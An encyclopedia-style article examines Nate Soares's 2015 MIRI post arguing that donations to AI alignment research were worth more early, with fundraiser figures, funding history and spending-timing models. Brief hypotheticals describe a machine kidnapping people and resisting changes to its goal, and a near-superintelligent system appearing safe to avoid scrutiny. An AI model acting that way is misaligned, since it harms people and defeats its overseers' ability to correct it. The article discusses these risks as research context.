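# Nate Soares's "Why Now Matters" (2015): the case for funding AI alignment research early

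## The post and the fundraiser it belonged to

*Why Now Matters* is a blog post of about 600 words by Nate Soares, then the new executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It appeared on MIRI's blog on 20 July 2015, in the first week of a six-week fundraising drive. A copy went up four days later on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in reasoning and AI. Soares claims that a donation to MIRI in 2015 was worth much more than one five years later, and that he would very likely take $10 million immediately over $20 million in 2020. He thought this because money for AI alignment would probably become easier to find, and because early growth would let MIRI help set the direction of a field that was just forming.

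AI alignment is research on making AI systems, especially ones more capable than people, pursue what their makers and users intend. Soares argued for such research in another post of the same week, MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015). He argued that people have a general ability to solve problems, and that machines could come to have far more of it. Such machines would shape the future, but they would not benefit people by default. As an example, he described a machine programmed to carry out whatever plan it predicts will lead to a cure for cancer. The shortest plan might involve kidnapping people for experiments and resisting anyone who tried to change the goal. Even if the machine understood what its makers had meant, nothing in its program would make it act on that understanding. Soares was least sure that a machine could gain a decisive advantage over humanity, though he still expected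 that it could.

### MIRI in the summer of 2015

MIRI was small, with a research team of three: co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, Benja Fallenstein, and Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician who had joined in March. Two more researchers were about to start, one in August and one in September. With those five on the payroll, MIRI had enough money to continue its current activities for about a year, according to its *Targets 1 and 2* (2015). *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, put MIRI's annual budget at about $1 million.

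Soares attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, while he was working at Google, and joined the staff soon afterwards. He took over as executive director on 1 June 2015 from Luke Muehlhauser, who left for a research job at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large philanthropic funder called Coefficient Giving since late 2025. Just before the handover, Soares (2015) wrote in *Introductions* that growing the research team was one of his top priorities. He therefore wanted a bigger MIRI before he wrote the post, which readers may fairly keep in mind.

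He also had reason to think that interest in alignment was growing outside MIRI. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year*, he counted fewer than five people working on alignment full-time in the summer of 2014. That July the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the long-term risks of AI systems much more intelligent than people, and within a year Bill Gates and Elon Musk were recommending it. On 2–5 January 2015, the newly formed Future of Life Institute gathered about 80 AI researchers, industry leaders and other experts in Puerto Rico. Soares expected to argue with people who thought the worry was misplaced, but found that most of them already agreed there was a problem. The institute's year-end newsletter, *2015: An Amazing Year in Review* (Conn, 2015), reported that by the end of the conference essentially everyone there had signed an open letter calling for research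 to make AI more robust and beneficial. Thousands of others signed later. Both accounts come from organisations with a stake in the event, but the list of signatories is public and included the heads of major AI laboratories.

A longer document on research priorities accompanied the letter and drew heavily on MIRI's technical agenda, a set of papers on open mathematical problems that MIRI's staff had written in time for the conference. This was a lot of influence for a three-person team, and Soares later cited it when he argued that MIRI could shape the field's direction.

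Musk soon pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research grants, and nearly 300 teams applied. Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that on 1 July the institute chose 37 of them to share about $7 million, with $4 million of Musk's programme held back for later. About $6 million of the first round came from Musk and the rest from Open Philanthropy, which added $1,186,000 after its staff read the applications and concluded that $6 million would leave a number of promising projects without a grant. They thought it very unlikely that the extra projects would otherwise have received anything from this grant round, though fairly likely that some would have found money elsewhere. In the spring of 2015, then, an outside funder that had read the proposals found more good work on AI safety than there was money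 to support. Economists of charity would call this a funding bottleneck, because lack of money, rather than of people or ideas, was limiting how much good work got done.

MIRI's own share was $299,310, of which $250,000 was for its main research programme over three years and $49,310 was for AI Impacts, a project that uses historical data to study where AI is heading. MIRI's researchers were also to collaborate on two grants to people at other institutions, worth $227,212 and $36,750. MIRI's *Assessing our past and potential impact* (2015) notes that its main award was the fourth-largest project grant of the round, but that at about $83,000 per year it was nowhere near enough to close the institute's funding gap.

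### Five targets instead of a match

In earlier summers MIRI had run matching drives, in which some of its largest donors pledged money on condition that smaller donors gave too. It dropped the format in 2015 and explained why in *Grants and fundraisers*, on 1 July. GiveWell and the writer Ben Kuhn had questioned whether matching worked. Most of MIRI's large donors were happy to give regardless of whether others did, so a small donor who believed a match had doubled her gift was probably mistaken. Matching also drew attention to the dealings between large and small donors, and MIRI wanted people to focus on the research.

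So the large donors put their money straight into the drive, and MIRI told everyone what it would do at each of five levels of funding. (The habit died hard. One donor on LessWrong, commenting under Soares's *MIRI's 2015 Summer Fundraiser!* (2015), offered to match five gifts of exactly $1,001 with money that would probably have stayed put otherwise, and five people took up the offer.) MIRI (2015) announced the levels as follows:

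| Target | MIRI's name for it | What the money would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | Continued growth | One to three more researchers, for a team of six to eight |
| $500,000 | Accelerated growth | A team of about ten, one or two type theorists, and a visiting scholar programme |
| $1.5 million | Taking MIRI to the next level | A full recruiting effort among top mathematicians worldwide, and more competitive job offers |
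| $3 million | Bolstering our fundamentals | Experiments in how to build a research team, specialist conferences, programming tournaments, and a longer runway |
| $6 million | A new MIRI | A second research team on a different approach to alignment |

Type theory lies between mathematics and computer science. MIRI wanted type theorists to build tools that would let a program inspect and check other programs written in its own language. Researchers could then study how a system might reason about systems like itself in working code as well as on a whiteboard. The visiting scholars would be professors who spent a summer at MIRI while it paid their summer salaries.

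When a LessWrong reader asked what the second team would work on, Soares answered that there were several candidates and MIRI had not settled on one. The team might take up an idea of the researcher Paul Christiano, who hoped to reduce the alignment problem to reliably predicting human behaviour. Or it might choose projects that would excite mainstream AI or security professionals, and so build stronger ties with academia.

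MIRI could already afford to go from three researchers to five, so donations would pay for faster growth. MIRI said it thought it could grow to only about ten researchers in the near term without a major increase in recruiting. Past $500,000, much of each dollar would have to be spent on recruiting before any of it could fund research. The value of growing faster depended on whether a team of eight or ten could achieve something in 2016 that the same team could not achieve in 2020.

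### The argument, step by step

This is the question that Soares took up in *Why Now Matters*. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. There is "a decent chance" that some very big funders will enter alignment within five years. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of American academic research, looked as though it might start funding AI safety. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the leading AI textbook, already had some money from DARPA, the research agency of the US military.
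2. The public money might never come, or it might go to all the wrong places, as Soares says happened with nanotechnology. If he had to bet, though, he would bet on funding being much easier to find in five years.
3. In 2015 the bottleneck is loosening but is not yet loose. MIRI can grow steadily on what it has. It cannot grow as fast as would be healthy, or run all the important programmes it has planned.
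4. An extra dollar therefore does more for MIRI in 2015 than it probably will in 2020.
5. Meanwhile AI researchers are coming round to the view that they should think about the long-term effects of their work, and have little consensus on how to go about it. That leaves room for people working today to help decide where the field goes.
6. MIRI's people have thought about these problems for a long time, so they are unusually well placed to do this. They could help keep the new interest from all going into short-term projects, such as safer drones and driverless cars.
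7. MIRI will probably grow a good deal at some point. If it starts in 2018 rather than 2015, it is "plausible" that it will already have missed a number of big opportunities.
8. Growth now is therefore worth much more than growth later, and so is a donation that pays for it.

Soares never fully states the fourth step, but his comparison between money now and money later makes little sense without it. The step also shows that his two reasons can fail separately. If the big funders had stayed away, money would have been as scarce in 2020 as in 2015, and the case for giving early would have rested entirely on MIRI's chance to shape a young field. If the funders had come and the field had ignored MIRI, money would still have been scarcer in 2015, but that would have been a reason to give early to any competent alignment group, not to MIRI in particular.

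The post is also only about *when* to give. Soares did not intend it to persuade donors who doubt that AI poses a special danger or that MIRI is the right group to work on it. The Future of Life Institute's *MIRI News* (2015), a reprint of a MIRI newsletter, reports that he and a colleague wrote the fundraiser posts together. MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015), published on the last day of the drive, listed the purpose of each post. *Four Background Claims* was meant to show that AI matters, and *MIRI's Approach* was meant to show that MIRI's research programme could make progress. *Assessing Our Past and Potential Impact* and *What Sets MIRI Apart?* made the case for MIRI in particular, and separate posts on the fundraising targets described what the money would buy. *An Astounding Year* and *Why Now Matters* addressed the timing. A further post, *When AI Accelerates AI*, gave a different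 reason to act soon, which was that AI progress might speed up and leave safety researchers less time than they expected.

Two readers raised questions that this division of labour left open. Maxwell Fritz, a quantitative trader, wrote that he accepted AI as a real concern but had no idea whether MIRI were the right people to work on it. He asked why MIRI was not overflowing with money if experts and very rich people were so impressed. Tristan Tager, a graduate student in mathematics, complained that MIRI published much of its own work without peer review. MIRI replied that large donors and grantmakers can be slow to act. It advised people who wanted detailed independent assessments of its research to wait, probably for a year or two, because academia is slow and many computer scientists had only just heard of the subject. In the meantime, it pointed to *Why Now Matters*.

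That answer is probably honest, but it is awkward for a careful donor. Together, the two posts imply that the evidence she wants will arrive in a year or two, and that her donation will do less good by then. If Soares is right about the timing, she has to choose between giving now on thin evidence and giving later, when it matters less. MIRI acknowledged that its evidence would not convince its most sceptical potential donors, and addressed people who did not need a detailed scholarly evaluation.

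### What the drive raised

MIRI's fundraiser passed its first target with four weeks to go and its second with about a week left. The total stood at $543,373 on the morning of 31 August, the last day. MIRI's *Our summer fundraising drive is complete!* (2015) reports a final count of $631,957 from 263 donors, and a later review by MIRI (2016) gives $632,011 after small corrections. The fundraiser was MIRI's largest up to then, well ahead of the $400,000 that *2013 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2013) reported as a record, but it raised only a little over two-fifths of the $1.5 million target. Much of the increase came from donors who gave between $5,000 and $50,000, of whom there were many more than usual.

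Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, judged the new format a success in his later review. He may be right, but MIRI changed the format in the same year that the open letter and Musk's grants brought it more attention than it had ever had. We therefore can't tell from the total how much the targets contributed, or how many donors were persuaded by Soares's argument about timing.

MIRI (2015) repeated the appeal in December, when it opened a winter drive with new targets of $150,000, $450,000, $1 million and $6 million. It told donors that their support would let it act on the opportunities described in *Why Now Matters*. MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016) first reported $351,298 from 175 donors, which the later review lowered to $328,148. The drive met its first target but not its second.

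The review reports total contributions of $1,584,109 for 2015, up 28% from the year before. About a third of that came from three new sources: a one-time gift of $219,000 from an anonymous donor, the first $166,943 of the Future of Life Institute grants, and at least $137,023 through Raising for Effective Giving, which advises donors on where to give. Together they more than made up for the loss of support from the investor Peter Thiel, who stopped giving that year. MIRI had raised its planned spending to about $1,825,000 a year, so another year like 2015 would leave it roughly $240,000 short. It estimated that by mid-2017 it would need close to $2 million a year to keep growing as planned.

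## The first reason: money for alignment would be easier to find later

Soares's first reason is a forecast that other people's money for alignment would be easier to find later. This matters to a donor deciding whether to give now or invest the money and give in a later year. In his post for MIRI, Soares preferred $10 million in 2015 to $20 million in 2020, which roughly implies that a donation would have to more than double in five years to justify waiting.

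### What the comparison implies

A sum that doubles in five years grows by 14.9% a year. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) puts the historical return on American shares at about 8.5% a year. At that rate, a donor who invested $10 million in 2015 could expect to have about $15 million in 2020. Soares therefore claimed more than he needed to. To persuade the donor to give at once, he only had to show that $10 million in 2015 would do more good than $15 million in 2020.

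Money could lose value this quickly because the first dollars pay for the best opportunities and later dollars pay for weaker ones. People often model these diminishing returns by assuming that the good done grows with the logarithm of total resources, so that every doubling adds the same amount of good. Let R₀ and R₅ be the funding, in millions of dollars, that would come in anyway in 2015 and 2020. Then $10 million in 2015 adds ln(1 + 10/R₀), and $20 million in 2020 adds ln(1 + 20/R₅). The first is larger exactly when R₅ > 2R₀. Under this assumption, then, Soares's preference is right exactly when other funding more than doubles in five years. For a donor who earns 8.5% a year on her savings, other funding only has to grow by about half for giving in 2015 to be better.

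What R refers to matters a lot. R is MIRI's own income if nobody else could do MIRI's work, but the whole field's funding if other groups could do work that was just as good.

The calculation also assumes that MIRI could spend $10 million right away, which is doubtful. That was more than six times what MIRI received in contributions in 2015, and well above the top target of its summer drive. MIRI spent about $7.5 million in total from 2016 through 2018, so some of the $10 million would have gone unspent until 2019, when money was already easier to find. The reasoning works better for a gift of $1,000, which MIRI could have spent within the year.

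### What happened to the money

MIRI's tax filings, which the news organisation ProPublica collects in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, provide a check on the forecast. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.58 | 1.65 | 2.26 |
| 2016 | 2.28 | 1.76 | 3.10 |
| 2017 | 5.85 | 2.12 | 7.65 |
| 2018 | 5.52 | 3.66 | 8.91 |
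| 2019 | 4.55 | 6.05 | 8.62 |
| 2020 | 7.63 | 7.72 | 9.56 |
| 2021 | 25.77 | 6.81 | 29.61 |
| 2022 | 1.60 | 5.33 | 23.76 |
| 2023 | 1.20 | 6.88 | 19.66 |
| 2024 | 0.60 | 6.51 | 15.24 |

Contributions to MIRI were 4.8 times as large in 2020 as in 2015. With these figures, the logarithmic rule gives $10 million in 2015 a value of 1.99 and $20 million in 2020 a value of 1.29. Matching the 2015 gift would have taken about $48 million in 2020.

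That margin depends on assuming that output grows with the logarithm of spending. Cook and Corlouer guess that doubling the money spent on research raises its output by about 23%, so output grows with spending to the power of 0.3. Each doubling then adds more than the one before, which favours the larger, later sum. The $10 million in 2015 is still better, but by about 8% instead of 55%.

Much of the new money came from a funder that was already involved. Open Philanthropy, which had added money to Musk's grant programme in 2015, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and, in 2017, a three-year grant worth $1.25 million a year. Later, cryptocurrency made some of MIRI's donors rich. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave it $15.6 million and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave about $4 million. These two gifts made up roughly three-quarters of that year's contributions.

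The public agencies that Soares had in mind were slower. The National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme of AI safety research for 2023 and 2024, with at least $5 million of that coming from Open Philanthropy. DARPA started programmes on AI that can explain its decisions and AI that resists deceptive inputs, but these had more to do with the reliability of existing systems than with MIRI's concerns. In April 2023 the British government committed £100 million to a taskforce on advanced AI models, more than the National Science Foundation's programme or MIRI's donors had provided. Money did become easier to find, as Soares predicted, but he was mostly wrong about where it would come from.

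MIRI's own income then fell to an average of $1.1 million a year from 2022 to 2024, less than it received in 2015. It was living on reserves built up in 2021, so its income may have been low partly because it had little need to ask for money. At the end of 2024, its reserves were still nearly seven times as large as at the end of 2015.

The forecast held up even better for the field as a whole. GiveWell put the 2015 budget of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, at about $1 million, the same as MIRI's. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, from early 2017, gives a broader estimate, in which spending on AI safety rose from $1.75 million in 2014 to $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. On those numbers, spending doubled in one year, well within the five years that Soares's forecast allowed. By 2021 Open Philanthropy alone was spending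 $80 million a year on risks from AI, according to Cook and Corlouer.

The best recent figures come from *ai safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people seeking grants. It lists eleven funders, whose giving adds up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. The totals are rough because some money is counted twice when funders give to one another, and many entries are guesses. The $350 million expected from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, is roughly twice what it moved in the first half of the year. The digest also counts what funders give, whereas the 2017 estimate counted what organisations spent. Still, funding grew more than a hundredfold on these figures, and no plausible correction would reduce that to less than a doubling.

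Soares also thought that the field might be funding-saturated within a few years, with so much money that further donations would add little. Coefficient Giving argues that AI safety is still underfunded for the size of the risks, and points out that philanthropists spent roughly $9–15 billion on climate change in 2023. Coefficient Giving is not a neutral judge, because it wants other donors to join it. But Soares's first reason holds even without saturation, as long as an extra dollar does less good than it did in 2015.

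### Reasons to wait

One reason to be suspicious of the claim is that it came from MIRI, the organisation asking for the money. A charity can say every year that this is the year to give, and MIRI repeated its appeal five months later. But Soares made a forecast that outsiders could check, and MIRI later applied the same logic against its own interest. In December 2017, when its reserves had grown, it told long-time supporters that this might be a better year than usual to support other projects, though it added that it knew of no better use for an extra dollar.

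A LessWrong reader objected that MIRI had enough money to run and to grow, but not enough to grow even faster, and was calling that a need. MIRI replied that Soares had not used the word "need", but that the summary was otherwise right. This means that a donor in 2015 was paying for researchers to start sooner, since MIRI would probably have hired some of them later anyway. That is consistent with Soares's argument, which was about what an extra dollar would add.

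By 2017, MIRI was no longer limited by money. It took in $5.8 million that year but spent only $2.1 million, partly because researchers left and it made fewer net hires than planned. MIRI also said that year that the amount of extra money it could use grew roughly in proportion to the number of researchers it could add. If so, its returns were closer to linear than logarithmic, and twice the money would have bought about twice the research, provided MIRI could hire enough researchers.

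A rough calculation can help a donor choose between giving early on thin evidence and giving later, when she knows more but her money does less. Suppose a small donor thinks there is an even chance that MIRI is the right group, and that a gift to the wrong group is worth nothing. Suppose also that she would know after two years, and that if MIRI were the wrong group, she could find another as good as she had hoped MIRI would be. If she gives now, she can expect half the value of a well-placed gift. If she waits, she can expect the full value plus about 18% from investment returns, minus whatever value the gift has lost because the field has grown.

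With logarithmic returns, giving now is better only if funding grows more than about 2.4-fold in those two years. The field's spending reached about $9 million in 2017, 2.7 times the 2015 figure, so she would have done slightly better by giving immediately. A donor who put MIRI's chances at only one in three would have done better by waiting.

Some economists think that donors should often wait much longer. Philip Trammell has modelled what Cook and Corlouer call a patient philanthropist, who cares almost as much about good done in the distant future as about good done today. If investments earn a steady return and spending has diminishing returns, such a donor should save most of her money to spend more later. The argument is strong when her savings grow faster than the rest of the field's money. Soares predicted that the field's money would grow faster, and in the ten years after 2015 AI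 safety funding grew much faster than the stock market.

Expected money can also disappear. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund financed with wealth from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and gave roughly $32 million to AI safety projects by August. FTX went bankrupt in November, the fund closed, and many groups had to return grants they had received in the three months before the bankruptcy. A donor who had spent all her savings in 2021, expecting FTX's money to come later, would have had nothing left to help them.

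Soares allowed for this kind of disappointment when he wrote that the public money might never come. Under the logarithmic rule, $10 million in 2015 was worth 1.99. A gift of $20 million in 2020 would have been worth 2.61 if MIRI's income had stayed at its 2015 level, but only 1.29 at the level it actually reached. If those were the two possible outcomes, Soares was right to prefer the earlier money as long as he put the chance of growth above 47%. He said he would bet on funding becoming much easier to find, which suggests that he put it above 50%. On this reason alone, his two-for-one offer was defensible, though only narrowly if he was just mildly confident.

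### Models of when to spend

Cook and Corlouer tried to work out when to spend all the money committed to AI safety by effective altruists, people who try to give where it will do the most good. They imagine one funder who controls all of this money and decides each year how much to save, how much to spend on safety research, and how much to spend on influencing the companies building AI. The funder aims to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, turns out well.

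With their default guesses, three equations describe how the funder's resources change:

- Money: dM/dt = rM − x − y, where x is spending on research and y is spending on influence. The return r starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%.
- Research: dK/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03K. Spending has diminishing returns, and old research slowly becomes less relevant.
- Influence: dI/dt = c(t) · y^0.2 · I^0.3 − 0.25I. Influence makes further influence easier to get, but half of it fades in under three years. The factor c(t) falls as more people compete for it, from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 in 2022.

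Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance of success is an S-shaped function of that preparedness: it rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off. The program searches for the spending plan with the best chance of success, averaged over the dates when AGI might arrive. These are roughly the shares of its money that the funder should spend each year until 2030:

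| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI most likely by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimate that the community was spending at most 3% a year. A month after publication, Cook added a check that allowed for uncertainty about nearly all the inputs. In that check, the best fixed rate was 4–6% a year, which still supports spending faster, but only by a modest amount.

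The model has about 40 adjustable inputs. Cook guessed their values, and says he thought about each for at least five minutes, sometimes no more. The model largely leaves out research funded by others, which he and Corlouer expect is its biggest weakness. They estimated the community's wealth at $32.3 billion, including $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, which went bankrupt 18 days after they published. Halving the money earmarked for AI safety lowers the model's success score from 0.317 to 0.219.

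New donors are the model's most important omission for Soares's argument. In the model, money grows only in proportion to what the funder already has, while Soares expected outsiders to bring their own money. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge the gap. They added a steady inflow of new funders in some preliminary experiments, and doubted that it would change their advice much. The S-shaped curve even gives a poor funder some reason to save, because a little money may achieve almost nothing until there is enough to reach the steep part. The field was certainly poor in 2015, but a small donor who expects much richer people to arrive has less reason to save up enough herself.

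Michael Dickens built a simpler model, which gives lower spending rates. In it, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing how much research is needed or when AGI will come. If the median date for AGI is about 2050, spending should peak at around 3% a year. If the median date is only a decade away, the funder should spend 5% a year at first and then 1–2%. If it is a century away, the funder should spend nothing for 50 years.

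The two models differ mainly in how they value leftover money. Dickens assumes that it can still do good after AGI arrives safely, so his funder has a reason to hold some back. In an earlier draft of his model, leftover money had no value, and the best strategy was to spend much faster, in some conditions all at once. Cook and Corlouer also give leftover money no value. In both models, shorter timelines call for faster spending, and Dickens thought it more likely than not that the community was spending too slowly.

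### The same argument ten years later

In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who usually gives away half his income, was considering dipping into his savings to give more. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors*, Kaufman (2025) explains that many employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, shared his outlook on charity and might soon be rich. In his example, a charity will receive $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year, and he can give it $200,000 now or $100,000 in each year. Giving the second $100,000 this year would add 9% to the charity's funding, but giving it next year would add only 1%.

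Kaufman's argument is the same as Soares's, but with a shorter wait and a known source of money. Kaufman is also a donor, who gains nothing from persuading others. He wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, before Open Philanthropy began funding it. He thought early money was especially useful when it helped a charity prepare to spend larger sums well, since programmes take time to expand. But he warned that Anthropic might fail, that its shares might stay hard to sell for a long time, or that its employees might prefer other causes.

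Anthropic's shares came to market sooner than expected and at a much higher valuation. When Kaufman wrote, forecasters expected the company to go public around June 2027, and people were discussing a valuation of $300 billion. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion more. Anthropic has also put shares worth about $74 billion into a fund for public benefit. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, a commitment worth $112 billion at the listing price of $83 a share, but they can withdraw those pledges.

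Very little of this money has reached charities. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. The fund has no timetable for its grants. It is also unclear how much will go to AI safety. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that charities that send cash to poor households or study wild animal welfare are preparing for a share of it.

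Even so, Kaufman's reasoning has held up for AI safety, because other funders did not wait for the Anthropic money. If the *ai safety funder bulletin* is roughly right, total giving more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, so a $100,000 gift in 2025 was about three times as large a share of the total as the same gift a year later.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. His projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Funding for AI safety would then depend on how well the companies whose products worry its donors do. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One commenter guessed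 the chance was above 10%. Another suggested that a crash might matter less than it seems, because money for AI safety would be worth much less if AI had stalled.

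## The second reason: early growth could shape the field

Soares's second reason was that a group present while a field is forming can influence everyone who joins later. In 2015, alignment had no agreed approach. If MIRI waited five or ten years to grow in earnest, Soares expected it to have far fewer chances to shape the field's methods and research agenda. This argument does not depend on richer funders arriving.

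The timing matters only if early choices are hard to undo. If researchers would drop a poor agenda as soon as they saw a better one, MIRI could have made its case just as well in 2018. Soares did not argue in the post that early choices are hard to undo, but Andrew Critch, who had just joined MIRI's research team, came closer to doing so that December.

In *MIRI needs funding to scale with other AI safety programs*, Critch (2015) pointed out that most academics who apply for a grant have already decided what to study, and then fit it to the grant's description. The new safety money might therefore pay for research that would have happened anyway, and AI safety might become a passing fad. He also thought that people in machine learning were good at solving problems they were given, but were not yet finding new ones. MIRI's researchers habitually looked for ways to break proposed solutions,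 as security professionals often do. Critch feared that if MIRI stayed small, the field would copy its 2014 list of problems without the self-critical method behind it.

Critch had the same interest in MIRI's growth as Soares, and his claim that almost nobody else was finding neglected problems was only his impression. He also saw fairly modest stakes, since he thought some of the newcomers would likely learn to look for new problems within five years. A bigger MIRI would mainly have saved the field that time.

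### Which work to do early

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord considered which kinds of work are worth doing early. He begins with a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help. Somebody who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may learn that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have solved it anyway. She could have chosen her work better if she had started later.

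Ord then describes four effects that favour early work:

- **Course setting.** If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, it gains more from turning early than from turning late.
- **Self-improvement.** A person or organisation that acquires a lasting skill, or becomes less likely to collapse, has longer to benefit from it.
- **Growth.** An hour spent recruiting people early may produce a hundred hours of work later, because recruits bring in further recruits. This slows down once a movement has reached the people who are easiest to interest, and growing too fast can change its values.
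- **Serial depth.** Some projects consist of steps that people must complete one after another, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. Extra workers cannot shorten such a project much. Ord was least sure of this effect, and the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done now was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or course setting was worth ten times as much now as later. He gave these as rough magnitudes, without a calculation. In a survey of AI experts, the median estimate of when human-level AI would become as likely as not was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. With 25 to 35 years to go, Ord advised people to spend the next decade mostly on growth and course setting, and to leave most of the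 specific research for later.

Ord's essay therefore supports only part of what MIRI asked donors to fund. Recruiting mathematicians and inviting professors for the summer were investments in growth. But the people MIRI hired would mostly work on agent foundations, its mathematical research into how an ideal reasoning agent should think and decide. This was the kind of specific research Ord wanted to postpone. He made exceptions for early research that might show whether a risk was credible, or make the subject respectable enough to attract academics. MIRI's technical agenda had arguably done this by January 2015, when the document accompanying the open letter drew on it, even if its mathematical problems turned out not to matter later.

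### Cotton-Barratt's reply

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Project, thought Ord's account left out uncertainty about the deadline. If advanced AI took fifty years to arrive, many other people would have time to work on its safety, but if it took fifteen, the few people already in the field would have to do most of the work. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), he argued that people already in the field should therefore aim some research at the possibility that AI would arrive early, even if they thought it unlikely.

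He compared two problems: S, in which human-level AI arrives soon, within 20 years, and L, in which it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. The value v of a little extra work on either problem is the probability p of facing that problem, multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it. Since nobody knew how hard the problems were, he assumed that the chance of success grows with the logarithm of the total work r. One more unit of work then adds an amount proportional to 1/r. He also included a factor n for how relevant today's work will turn out to be, which is where nearsightedness comes in. This gives:

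v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

He asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates of the three ratios. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. AI arriving soon was much less likely, but far fewer people would have worked on the problem by then, so direct work on it was about three times as valuable.

His second model counts only growth. He assumed that the total work ever done on each problem grows exponentially, so that somebody who raises it by 1% today leaves it 1% higher from then on. With logarithmic returns, that extra 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline comes. The answer then depends only on the probabilities and on the work h that people have already done:

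v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The median estimate of the last ratio was 3, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. By this measure, work on the early problem was about two-thirds as valuable as work on the later one.

Cotton-Barratt made the models err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The individual estimates varied so much that multiplying the lowest answers to each question in the first model gives about 0.12, while multiplying the highest gives about 153. He concluded that neither problem was likely to be several orders of magnitude more important than the other, and that people might be neglecting the early one.

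This made the case for funding direct research in 2015 stronger than it was in Ord's essay. It is less clear that this strengthened the case for MIRI's research. Cotton-Barratt suggested that people preparing for AI to arrive early might have to make assumptions about what kind would be built, and solve the problem for that kind. MIRI's mathematics was about reasoning agents in general, which is better suited to a world with plenty of time before AI arrives.

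### If AI speeds up AI research

MIRI gave its own reason for early research in *When AI Accelerates AI*, which it published on 3 August 2015. The author was most likely Rob Bensinger, whom the Future of Life Institute names as the writer of MIRI's newsletter. He acknowledged that people who start earlier run a larger risk of misdirecting their efforts. But he expected AI that could match human scientists to arrive during a period of unusually fast progress, or to cause one, and MIRI's post gives four possible causes:

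- Progress in automating science and engineering can include progress in automating AI research.
- If advanced AI is very hard to build, people may first need other inventions that speed up research in general.
- Progress may come in jumps. If software stalls while computers keep getting cheaper, a breakthrough could spread and improve very quickly on the hardware already available.
- As AI becomes more capable, investors will put more money into it, especially if companies or countries are racing.

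Advanced AI may still be far off, and the second and third causes are compatible with a long wait. But it may continue to look distant until shortly before it arrives. A speedup would also shorten the time between the first AI systems advanced enough to guide safety research and when that research must be ready.

Bensinger considered whether safety work might speed up too. Interest in safety would probably grow as AI advanced, but so might spending on making AI more capable. A system close to superintelligence would also have an incentive to appear safe, which could make safety work seem less necessary just when it mattered most. People might hand safety research to AI systems, but he expected it would take a special effort to do this safely before AI was doing a comparable amount of capabilities research.

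AI now measurably speeds up AI research. The research organisation METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Somebody who had planned in 2015 to begin safety research when AI looked close would have very little time left on that extrapolation.

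### Research that more people cannot hurry

Soares later put much more weight on serial depth than Ord had. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), he imagines that aligning advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people are available. If advanced AI is 26 years away, a discovery that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work.

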